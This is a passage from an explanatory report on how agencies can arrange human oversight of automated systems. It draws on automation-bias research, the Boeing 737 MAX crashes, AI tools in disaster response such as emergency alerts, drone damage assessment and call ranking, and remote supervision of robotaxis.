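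This means the riskiest moment often comes after the person has taken control, which is a good reason to keep automatic emergency braking active through the handover. It doesn't mean the drivers made things worse, since the gap was already shrinking and brakes take time to work.

### What an overseer needs

Two recent frameworks turn these findings into conditions that an agency can check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, use a list by the philosopher Sarah Sterz and colleagues, who hold that overseers are effective only if they can intervene, know enough to see when to do so, are in control of themselves (not exhausted or drunk, for instance), and want to do the job properly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, ask in more detail whether the right information exists, whether the person can notice and interpret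 it, whether the person is able to act, and whether any action is feasible at that moment.

Together they come to roughly five conditions:

| Condition | What to check | How it could fail in the canyon county |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Do the facts that would reveal an error reach the overseer in time? | The screen doesn't give the age of the wind reading |
| Understanding | Does the overseer know what those facts mean? | The officer sees that the reading is an hour old but doesn't know that the fire model needs fresh data |
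| Authority | Can the overseer stop or change the action? | Rejecting a draft requires the consent of a commander who isn't answering |
| Time | Is there enough time to check and act? | The officer is handling three other incidents |
| Motive | Does the overseer have a reason to look hard? | The agency measures how fast officers approve drafts |

Deployers most often forget that the person needs a motive to catch errors. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting the AI's output quickly. The job can also be dull, as Faas and colleagues saw when they asked computer scientists and psychologists to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate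 on borderline cases.

European law requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems, but competence addresses only part of the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to the technical design and the organisation as well as the user. Training officers therefore won't fix a design flaw such as a screen that hides the age of the data.

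An officer who handles one draft at a time can't know that the tool has left out the same campsite in every drill this year. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend a second layer of oversight, in which other staff review results over days or weeks and can have the system changed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved a function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. It relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

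Boeing had counted on pilots to counter MCAS faults. It assumed that a crew would treat such a fault like a runaway stabiliser, which pilots already train for, and respond within seconds. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual, so the Indonesian crew had to counter a function nobody had told them about.

Boeing also tested the assumption poorly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the company's simulator tests had not reproduced the other warnings that a failed sensor sets off. The crews in the two accidents had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting instrument readings at the same time.

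The first crew lacked information about the fault. By the second crash, Boeing had told airlines about it and how to respond. The Ethiopian crew knew most of this and cut the power to the stabiliser motor, but they had no workable way to correct the stabiliser because they were flying too fast to turn it by hand.

A deployer can guard against the first failure by getting the developer to list everything the system may do on its own and checking that the overseers know the list. Guarding against the second requires a rehearsal with the noise and competing alarms that would accompany a real fault.

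### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who researches government use of algorithms, thinks many oversight rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that staff may use their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green concludes from the evidence that people can't oversee algorithms in any of these ways. They follow bad advice from the algorithms, reject good advice, and don't improve much with explanations or training.

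Green also argues that promising human review makes a flawed tool look safe enough to buy, and then lets its buyers blame the reviewer when it fails. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The vendors blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green would hold the chief and the vendors responsible, because they chose the tool.

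Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before using it, the agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The evidence would come from experiments, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would do the work. An elected body or the public would have to approve the plan, and monitoring would continue after launch. Green accepts that a trustworthy algorithm can run mostly by itself when the decision needs little discretion. In doubtful cases, people would keep making the decision without the algorithm.

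One could reply that the evidence is less bleak than Green suggests. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed court judgments with an AI's help caught most of its mistakes, and its good advice helped them more than its bad advice hurt. Green himself cites a child-welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. These results are encouraging for paperwork that someone can correct later, but less so for decisions where a missed mistake could send cars toward a fire.

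The research also provides only weak support for general claims. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on oversight either uses controlled and mostly artificial tasks or is conceptual. This weakens Green's claim that oversight fails and any vendor's claim that it works equally, so the agency has reason to run its own test.

The most serious objection in disaster response is the harm that waiting could do. A county with four emergency staff can't run a series of laboratory experiments. If it can't use the tool until it has run them, an exhausted officer will go on drawing evacuation zones by hand, and nobody has measured how often that goes wrong either. Counties that buy the same product could share the testing, and the amount of proof required could depend on how much harm an error would do. With those changes, Green's burden of proof seems right. A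 vendor or agency that relies on human review to make a system safe should be able to say how many errors the reviewers catch.

### Which remedies work

There is good evidence for asking for the person's judgment first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises experiments with people, reports that they rely on an AI less blindly if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. The duty officer could mark the zones on a plain map before opening the draft. That would take up some of the ten minutes, and it wouldn't remove the AI's influence. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, and still gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own. Some of that influence is sensible, since good advice ought to change people's minds.

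Showing uncertainty has a weaker record. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from displaying the AI's confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a related idea, "Top-2" assistance, on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. Explanations can increase over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with working it out alone. On this evidence, "wind reading 58 minutes old" would probably help an officer more than "confidence 87 percent", because the officer can act on it.

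A heavy workload can make experts as well as beginners less likely to catch a system's errors. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome this. A staffing plan that works on a quiet day may therefore fail during a fire.

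The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's errors less often when a correction took extra work. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's sign-off to override a system's recommendation but nothing to accept it, which makes agreeing easier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for a reason in both cases.

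The case for rotating shifts is inferred from the half-hour limit on attention. But the operators Bainbridge described needed 15 to 30 minutes to build up a picture of the plant, so if staff change every half hour without an overlap, the person on watch may never know what is going on. The new overseer should sit beside the old one for a while before taking over, which takes more staff time.

Practising without the system protects skills. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, failing that, train on a simulator. A crude simulator can teach the basics, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can include faults that nobody has thought of, so the training should cover general strategies as well as set responses. The evidence that skills fade is stronger than the evidence on how much practice is needed to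 keep them. Gaube and colleagues cite signs of fading skills even among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies.

In a second experiment by Skitka, with 144 students, several popular safeguards didn't reduce errors. These were adding another crew member, telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Participants who were taught about automation bias followed fewer of the six wrong instructions (2.59, against 3.84 after ordinary training), but they missed just as many unannounced events. A second signature on an evacuation order may therefore add little, especially if the second person looks at the same screen and assumes that the first one checked.

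### Testing an overseer with planted errors

An agency can measure how well its overseers do by hiding known errors in an exercise, much as Skitka and colleagues did.

1. Collect drafts that the tool produced for drills and past fires, and have experienced staff establish which are correct.
2. Plant errors that would matter, such as the wrong zone, old wind data, a missing campsite, or a Spanish text that names a different road.
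3. Mix them with correct drafts on a training system that has no connection to the public alert channel. Tell the officers that some drafts may be wrong, but not which or how many.
4. Reproduce the real conditions, including the hour, the time limit, the phone calls and the other alarms.
5. Record every decision and how long it took. When an officer rejects a wrong draft, check that the officer also found the actual error.
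6. Give a comparison group the same incidents without the tool.

The correct drafts are as important as the planted errors, because an officer who rejects everything would catch every error. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to oversight, separates the ability to tell good from bad from the willingness to say "bad". It uses two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong drafts that the officer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct drafts that the officer rejects. The ability to tell them apart is

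d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. (z is 0 for 50 percent, about 1.28 for 90 percent and about −1.28 for 10 percent.) A d′ of zero means that the officer is guessing.

| | Wrong drafts rejected | Correct drafts rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 90% | 40% | 1.53 |
| Officer B | 60% | 5% | 1.90 |

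Officer A catches more errors, but Officer B is better at telling good drafts from bad and needs more evidence before rejecting one. If B rejected 40 percent of the correct drafts, as A does, the standard model predicts that B would catch 95 percent of the wrong ones. A therefore needs better information or training, while B may only need to be told that, in this county, a wrong order does more harm than a delayed one.

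A good score is stronger evidence when the test includes more planted errors. An officer whose true detection rate is 90 percent has a 4.7 percent chance (0.9 to the power 29) of catching 29 out of 29, and an officer with a lower rate has a smaller chance. A perfect score on 29 errors therefore supports a detection rate above 90 percent with about 95 percent confidence. At the same confidence, supporting a rate above 95 percent takes 59 out of 59, and above 99 percent takes 299 out of 299. If the officer misses one, the agency needs 46 planted errors to support the 90 percent figure. By the same arithmetic, an officer who accepts all of 59 correct drafts probably has a false-alarm rate below 5 percent.

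This assumes that the planted errors are independent and resemble the real ones. Catching 29 misspelled road names doesn't show whether an officer would notice old wind data. The exercise also contains far more errors than normal work. At a real error rate of 2 percent, 29 errors would be spread over about 1,450 drafts, and an officer who has seen hundreds of good drafts in a row won't be as alert as one in an exercise. The agency should treat the score as the best it can expect in live use. It shouldn't make the live system fail more often to keep officers alert, because Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting it, and a planted error could reach the public.

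### Warning signs in live use

Between exercises, the system's records can reveal that oversight is weakening. Signs worth looking for include:

- overrides that fall to zero;
- approvals that take less time than reading the draft would;
- the same few words given as the reason for every decision;
- overrides that cluster at the start of a shift;
- large differences between officers who handle similar cases;
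- overrides that fall more heavily on one neighbourhood or ethnic group;
- alarms that staff have muted;
- errors that come to light through residents or field crews when an overseer had approved the draft.

A falling override rate needs careful interpretation, because overrides also fall when the tool gets better. The exercise results help estimate how many rejections to expect. If the tool is wrong 2 percent of the time, and officers catch 60 percent of its errors and reject 5 percent of its correct drafts, they should reject about six drafts in every hundred. At those rates, a run of 100 drafts with no rejections would occur by chance less than once in 500 times, so it probably means that the tool has changed or the officers have stopped checking the drafts.

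To check whether officers are rubber-stamping the system's drafts, an agency can have someone re-examine a random sample of approved drafts without knowing what the officer decided. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends such audits for this purpose. They suit frequent decisions, such as ranking emergency calls. A county that sends three evacuation orders a year makes too few decisions to usefully measure how often officers override the system, so it will have to rely on exercises.

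## Arranging oversight of AI in disaster response

Evacuation warnings, damage maps and emergency calls need different kinds of oversight because they differ in how long a decision can wait and how serious a mistake would be.

| | Public warning and evacuation | Damage assessment from images | Ranking emergency calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI produces | Forecasts, zones, draft messages, translations | A damage label for each building or stretch of road | A suggested priority for each call |
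| Who acts on it | The duty officer, then residents | Emergency managers who send out crews and aid | Call-takers and dispatchers |
| Time available | Minutes for a flash flood or wildfire, days for a hurricane | Hours, up to about a day | Seconds to minutes |
| Cost of a wrong output | People stay in danger, or leave needlessly and trust the next warning less | Crews go to the wrong streets and miss damaged homes | Someone in danger waits behind someone who isn't |
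| Where the main check belongs | Before sending, and again on what phones receive | Before the map goes to emergency managers | On the calls that the system ranks low |

According to SAPEA, AI does best at standardised, data-heavy work on hazards that recur often in similar conditions, such as floods, wildfires and droughts. AI weather models have outperformed the best conventional ones at ranges of up to ten days, including on the tracks of tropical cyclones. Image-recognition programs can go through satellite and drone pictures faster than staff can. But good results may not carry over to other places. A flood model that works in one river basin can fail in another with different terrain, sensors and historical records. Models also tend to be overconfident when conditions change, so SAPEA suggests combining them with conventional forecasts, which often work better for events unlike those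 in the past.

Performance is harder to judge when there is no right answer to compare with. SAPEA describes two methods that used the same data to rank the communes of Burkina Faso by social vulnerability. Many communes that ranked among the most vulnerable under one method ranked among the least vulnerable under the other. An agency that uses such a ranking to decide where to send aid should know that a different method might have led it to send the aid elsewhere.

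Researchers have studied how much control people need over weapons, automated vehicles and medical systems, but SAPEA found no such evidence for crisis tasks. The last row of the table is therefore based on reasoning about time and cost, and on a few documented cases.

### Public warning and evacuation

Greenberg and Anderson (2026) report in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* that emergency managers named public information and warning as critical to their work more often than any other function. They gathered the views of 49 people from 37 organisations for the AIDE Initiative, which the Markle Foundation, an American charity, launched to promote responsible use of AI in disasters. When participants used AI, it was most often a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, for jobs such as translation, note-taking and planning. Some had a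 tool their employer had approved. Others, or their staff, used personal accounts, and those who did said they entered only public information because they didn't fully understand where their data went.

Participants whose organisations had not yet approved a chatbot worried about how their teams might be using one, and feared that staff, especially the less experienced, would miss errors and act on them. The initiative's summary, Aspen Digital's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), lists overreliance among practitioners' concerns and treats informal use as a sign of both risk and unmet demand. A group of 49 can't show how common the practice is, but Bittle's *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (2026) reports that most agencies don't permit generative AI and that experts believe its use is widespread anyway. A ban that staff ignore may be worse than permission with conditions,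 because hidden use goes unchecked.

Bittle also reports that in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate graphic, made with a chatbot, showing where Hurricane Isaias might bring a "sting jet" of high winds to the coast. Bittle heard this from Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama and had heard it from a meteorologist. According to Myers, the manager wanted people to focus on the risk, and the chatbot did what he asked.

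The manager was in control, requesting the graphic and choosing to publish it, but approval by someone without a forecaster's knowledge offers little protection against a forecasting error. A meteorologist should have checked the graphic before it went out, and there is usually enough time before a hurricane to call the National Weather Service. An agency could also limit chatbots to shortening or translating official forecasts. The facts would then come from forecasters, and an officer could compare the chatbot's version with the original without expertise in meteorology.

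At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, staff in Los Angeles County used software from the company Genasys to send an evacuation alert to people near the Kenneth Fire. They had targeted the alert correctly, but it went to phones across the county, which has nearly ten million people. This was not an AI failure, but it matters for AI oversight because the staff's approval did not prevent the error.

Congressman Robert Garcia, who represents part of the county, led an inquiry. His office's summary, *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (2025), traces the error to Genasys's software. The outline of the warning area never reached the federal system that passes alerts to phones. Genasys believes a network disruption was the cause. The software displayed no warning that the outline was missing, and the alert went to the whole county. According to Firehouse's *Technology Wasn't Responsible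 for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says*, the company agrees that staff drew the area correctly. Los Angeles County (2025) knows of nothing unusual on the staff's screen before they sent the alert.

The county was responsible for the wording of the message, which announced an evacuation warning "in your area" (Campus Safety, *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic*, 2025). A reader in Long Beach couldn't tell from this that the fire was many miles away. Garcia's office concluded that clearer wording and a time stamp would have reduced the confusion. The county replied that its alerts do name places or link to a map, and that the federal system allows only 90 or 360 characters. The county has since added the date and time to its templates.

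Staff cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later. The state sent phone alerts on the county's behalf until the end of January. Genasys couldn't reproduce the fault, but its software now displays a warning when an alert is about to go county-wide. Some phones also kept receiving old alerts for days. The county first heard that phone equipment was releasing stored messages as its power came back. Garcia's office later ruled out downed towers and blamed overloaded networks, messages without unique identifiers and alerts set to run for too long.

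In a shared system like this one, an officer reviewing an alert before approval can't catch a fault that arises afterward, so someone also has to check what went out. The software can show the area and the number of phones as the alert network received them, and a staff member outside the zone can watch whether a test phone rings. A place name in the message helps too, because people who receive it by mistake can see that it isn't for them. The same measures would apply if an AI had drawn the zone.

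The extra checks have to be quick, because a late warning can be far worse than a false one. On the night the January fires began in Los Angeles County, officials sent no evacuation warnings for hours to west Altadena, where the Eaton fire killed 17 people, according to Firehouse's *Did L.A. County's New Emergency Alert System Hurt Response?*. An outside review blamed the late warnings on a lack of resources and outdated alert policies, according to Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025).

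### Damage assessment from images

After recent disasters, drone teams have delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of pictures a day, more than specialists on the scene could look through. CLARKE, a system from Texas A&M University, labels the damage to each building and road in these pictures. The drone team photographs an area and stitches the pictures into one map on a laptop. A data manager receives the map, runs CLARKE, checks the labels and posts the results for emergency managers.

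*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) reports that the AI system CLARKE assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes after hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026) reports that 125 responders from 63 agencies had trained on CLARKE by November 2026. In the same source, Thomas Manzini, one of CLARKE's developers, says it gives managers an assessment within minutes instead of 18 to 24 hours.

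The developers measure the system's accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the system's labels are right with how many of the real cases it finds. The 2024 version scored 0.554 on four disasters that were not in its training data, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version scored 0.834 in a May 2026 exercise in Florida and Missouri.

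This doesn't show that the system improved, because the two figures are calculated differently. The earlier figure weights five damage classes equally, including the rare ones. The later figure weights every building equally, so it is roughly the share of buildings that CLARKE labelled correctly. Only 31 of the 320 buildings in the exercise had any damage, so a program that labelled every building undamaged would have scored about 0.90. Manzini and colleagues describe the building assessment as mature, but accept that the exercise was a weak test of how well the model recognises typical damage. The exercise did show that the system worked on new terrain in Missouri and that nobody had to align the building outlines with the images by hand. Misalignment had cut performance by at least 39 percent during the 2024 hurricanes.

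CLARKE's road assessment marked 35 percent of about 50 kilometres of road as damaged, when the true figure was around 5 percent. At most about one marked kilometre in seven was therefore really damaged. Shadows, dark tar and road lines that didn't match the pictures caused errors. The developers concluded in October 2026 that the road assessment was not ready for use, but the university still promoted it in an article the next month as a way to plan safer routes.

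Users may not need high accuracy for every purpose. In tabletop exercises that Manzini ran with emergency practitioners in Florida, participants were open to results that were 50 percent accurate if they arrived within a day, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*. Manzini infers that today's models are good enough to use. The article doesn't give the number of participants or define accuracy. The definition matters because 50 percent accuracy is much better than guessing among five damage classes, but may be no better than guessing whether a road is passable. A rough map can help a manager decide which neighbourhood to visit first, but it isn't enough to determine whether a particular house is safe.

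The practitioners' tolerance may also reflect how little they asked about the model's performance. When the developers trained 91 of them, only one question was about how well it performed. They were more interested in whether the results would fit into their existing software. This is a reasonable concern, but it means someone else has to be responsible for the model's accuracy.

During the 2024 hurricanes, users inspected reported road damage immediately but largely ignored roads that the system had marked as clear, so they found false alarms much easier to tolerate than missed damage, according to *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025). If crews treated buildings the same way, they would correct false reports of damage as they went, but a damaged house labeled "no damage" could wait for days. The data manager should draw a random sample of "no damage"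 labels and check them against the pictures. If all 59 labels in a sample of 59 are right, the error rate among all "no damage" labels is probably below 5 percent, by the same arithmetic as for planted errors.

Manzini and colleagues say that someone skilled in machine learning must do the check carefully. They warn that developers who release unchecked results could be legally liable. The check takes little time compared with the rest of the process. In the exercise, CLARKE needed 3.5 minutes on average, while uploading the pictures took about an hour, even with phone networks intact. Running the system beside the drone team would save most of that hour, but the team may have no one qualified to check the output. One compromise would be to analyse the pictures in the field and send only the small results file, with a few sample pictures, to a data manager elsewhere. Each map should also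 state when the drone flew, who checked the labels and which layers nobody should rely on, because people who had no contact with the data manager will use it.

### Ranking emergency calls

When someone phones an emergency number, a call-taker typically asks set questions and assigns the call a priority. AI can transcribe or translate the conversation, suggest a priority, or rank waiting calls. EU law treats such ranking systems as high-risk. SAPEA lists AI call handling among the local uses of AI in a crisis, the uses that most need knowledge of local conditions. The evidence on accuracy is much thinner than for damage assessment, so an agency has to test the system on its own recorded calls. The test should include calls from people who whisper, speak another language or are somewhere noisy.

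Checking only the top of the system's queue would miss the worst errors, which are emergencies ranked too low. Those errors can stay hidden until the caller phones again or dies. When the system ranks a minor problem too high, the crew discovers the mistake on arrival, though someone else may have waited longer as a result.

Suppose a system ranks 300 calls as low priority during a storm, and six of them are life-threatening. Listening to all the recordings at a minute each would take five hours. A random check of 30 calls has only a 47 percent chance of including even one of the six. Random checks are useful for measuring the system's performance over a season, but they can't be relied on to find those six callers in time to help them.

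A better safeguard is to let the system raise the priority that the set questions gave a call, but never lower it. A person should also phone back anyone who has waited longer than a fixed time. Raising too many calls, however, fills the top of the queue and delays the real emergencies there. The agency should set a limit on the share of calls raised and investigate when the system exceeds it. A person should also confirm that calls are duplicates before the system merges them, since two callers who report smoke on the same street may be looking at different fires.

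### A procedure for an emergency agency

An agency can put these arrangements in place before the season starts.

1. List the approved uses. Greenberg and Anderson advise issuing a policy early, even an interim one. It might let staff translate a forecast with an approved chatbot but forbid them to make a hazard map with one. It should also name the decisions that stay with people, such as which of two settlements gets the only fire engine.
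2. Name a decision-maker and a deputy for every shift, and let either of them act without further consent. More than half of local agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, so many will have to share the role with a neighbour or the state. California's warning centre, which stood in for Los Angeles County, can send alerts for all 58 counties.
3. Agree on thresholds. These are the river levels, wind speeds or forecast probabilities at which someone must decide, and the agency should set them when nobody is under pressure.
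4. Give each decision a time limit and a default that applies if nobody decides. The default depends on the harm. For a flood zone with fixed boundaries, it may be to send the warning. For a wildfire order that could fill the only road with the wrong cars, it may be to call the next person on the list and tell everyone to get ready.
5. Keep a manual method for when power or data fails. During Hurricane Ian in 2022, data managers had to drive hard drives to emergency centres because the networks couldn't carry the pictures. Manzini's team quickly overwhelmed its satellite internet link as well. Paper maps, radios and a computer that can run the software offline are all worth having.
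6. Exercise the whole chain, from sensor to phone. Los Angeles County's alert software had been in use for about a month when the fires began, according to Firehouse, which raises the question of how much practice staff had had. CLARKE's exercise exposed the slow uploads and the bad road labels. Adding pictures from past disasters would also have tested whether it could recognise serious damage.
7. Review every event, including false alerts and near misses. The outside review of the Los Angeles fires left out the mistaken county-wide alert, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*. One county official explained that the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires. The county's information centre said that Garcia's office had already dealt with the alert, although the congressman's report had suggested that the review look into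 it further.

The threshold for a warning can come from a short calculation. A warning is worth sending when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability of a flood, L is the harm that a warning would prevent if the flood comes, and C is the harm from a needless warning. This gives a threshold of C / (C + L). If L is nine times C, the agency should warn at a 10 percent probability. C should include lost trust, since people who have left home for nothing may stay put next time. The calculation also assumes that the forecast probabilities are accurate. An agency that doubts this can add a trigger that doesn't depend on the model, such as a reading from a river gauge.

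### One flood warning, minute by minute

In this invented example, a flood takes 60 minutes to travel from an upstream gauge to Mill Lane, where 180 households live. They need 30 minutes to leave, so the warning has to go out within 30 minutes of the flood reaching the gauge. The county allows ten minutes for the decision, which leaves 20 in reserve. If nobody decides in time, the system sends a standard warning to a fixed zone. Staff wrote the text and drew the zone before the season, so the default warning is never an AI draft that nobody has read. The county board approved this arrangement in public, regardless of how much government immunity might protect it from lawsuits.

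| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | At 2:10 a.m. the gauge passes 3.5 metres, the agreed trigger. The model gives a 70 percent chance that water will reach Mill Lane. The system pages the decision-maker and starts the ten-minute clock. |
| 3 | The decision-maker hasn't answered, so the system pages the deputy, who does. |
| 4 | The deputy checks the time of the reading and looks at a second gauge downstream. It is rising too, so a stuck sensor is unlikely. |
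| 6 | The AI's draft tells residents to leave by River Road, which floods at this level. The deputy discards it and picks the standard text, which sends them up School Hill. |
| 7 | The screen shows one zone and about 400 phones, as in the plan. The deputy sends the warning. |
| 8 | A test phone on Mill Lane rings and one at the county office stays silent. If the office phone had rung, the deputy would have sent the correction that staff keep ready. |
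| 10 | The clock runs out. If nobody had acted, the standard warning would go out now. |
| 15 | Fire crews reach Mill Lane and help residents who can't leave alone. |
| 37 | Most households should be on higher ground. |
| 60 | The water arrives. |

If the second gauge had been flat, the deputy could have paused the clock for five minutes and sent someone to look at the river. The county allows only one such pause, because a second would cut into the time residents need to leave.

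A gauge that stops reporting after the river passes the trigger level may have washed away, so the county treats missing data as if the river were rising and lets the countdown continue. If the office loses power, the deputy radios the state warning centre, which holds a copy of the alert text and the zone. If the phone network is down, fire crews sound the siren and go from door to door. This takes 15 minutes longer than a phone alert, which is part of the reason for keeping 20 minutes in reserve.

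At the review that week, the county would ask why the decision-maker didn't answer the page and why the drafting tool selected a road that floods. The county would also check other zones' drafts for the same error, since the tool may be using one faulty road map for all of them.

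## Arranging oversight of automated vehicles

The county in the flood example had ten minutes to decide, and a standard warning went out if nobody did. The overseer of a car in traffic may have one second. The car's usual fallback is to stop, which can be dangerous in a junction or a fast lane. Companies use five oversight arrangements, which differ in where the person is and how much of the driving that person does.

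| Arrangement | What the person sees | What the person can do | Time to act | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver supervising driver assistance (Level 2) | The road | Steer, brake or switch the feature off | About a second, often without warning | The car may carry on into the hazard; many models sound alarms and then slow down |
| Driver who must take over on request (Level 3) | Perhaps a film, then the road | Take back the driving | Around ten seconds | The car brings itself to a stop, sometimes in its lane |
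| Safety operator in the vehicle | The road, and often a display of what the software detects | Steer, brake or stop the vehicle | About a second, often without warning | The vehicle carries on as its software dictates |
| Remote assistance | Camera pictures, and in some systems the planned path | Answer a question, approve a plan or suggest a path | Seconds, usually while the car waits | The car waits, settles the question itself or pulls over |
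| Remote driving | Live video, slightly delayed | Steer, brake and accelerate | Fractions of a second, continuously | The car has to stop by itself |

### A person in the vehicle

A Level 2 driver can't count on a warning before having to take over. Waymo (2026), which competes with ride services that use such cars, proposed in a filing to California's regulator that those services be required to tell passengers about the driver's role and get their consent before each trip.

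UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries apply to Level 3 systems, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds after a takeover request before the car begins to stop on its own. In some studies, drivers took nearly 20 seconds on average to take over, so the stop has to be safe without the driver's help.

A safety operator watches the road as a Level 2 driver does, but as a paid job. The employer can choose and train the operators, keep their shifts short and use a cabin camera to check that they are watching. This arrangement suits software that has not yet been shown to be safe, although the test driver in the Tempe crash was also paid to watch the road and had been looking away from it.

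### Remote assistance

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Most describe similar systems. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, remote staff see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and they also see the software's planned next move. Motional's cars stop and propose a plan, which a remote agent approves or replaces, for example with two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. Waymo says its remote staff answer a car's request in seconds on average, and that the software resolves most requests before the answer arrives.

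The companies differ more in what happens when no answer comes. Aurora wants its trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars stay stopped, and the company may send someone to the scene. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that this behaviour should affect a car's SAE level. If the car keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stopping place while it waits, it is Level 4. If it just pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label.

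The companies also say that their software would reject dangerous advice. But *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a US National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it wrong information. Software can refuse a path that would hit something its sensors detect, but it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer to a question it sent because it was unsure.

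### Remote driving and the Tesla crashes

The carmaker Tesla gives its remote staff more control than the other six companies do. Its letter to Markey says that they may drive a car directly as a last resort, but they can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Waymo has a narrower tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road, at 2 mph and with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

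Delay matters more in remote driving than in remote assistance, because the remote driver is reacting to images of where the car was a moment ago. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and nearly 9 metres at 65 mph.

Tesla has reported three crashes under remote control, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026):

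- In July 2025, a remote operator in charge of a car in Austin drove it over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026, another operator drove a car into a construction barricade in Austin at 9 mph.
- In May 2026, an operator helping a car out of a dead-end street in Houston hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

The Houston crash caused no injuries, and no passengers were aboard in either Austin crash. Both Austin crashes happened below Tesla's 10 mph limit, so the limit doesn't prevent crashes, though it reduces the damage they cause.

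Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was behind the wheel in both Austin crashes. Each time, the monitor had called for help, and the helper then drove the car into something the monitor may have been able to see directly. When two people can control a car, the procedure has to specify which of them is responsible for braking.

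Crash reports include only the remote interventions that ended in a collision, so Electrek's remark that all the reported ones did doesn't show how often interventions lead to crashes. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate that rate, because the companies don't disclose how often remote staff intervene. Markey had also asked about every crash in which remote staff played a part. Tesla didn't answer that question in its March 2026 letter, although both Austin crashes had already happened. Those crashes became public in May, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions.

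### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also requested confirmation from a remote worker that it could cross, and waited for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company adopted this check out of caution early in its deployment, and that it had worked in smaller outages.

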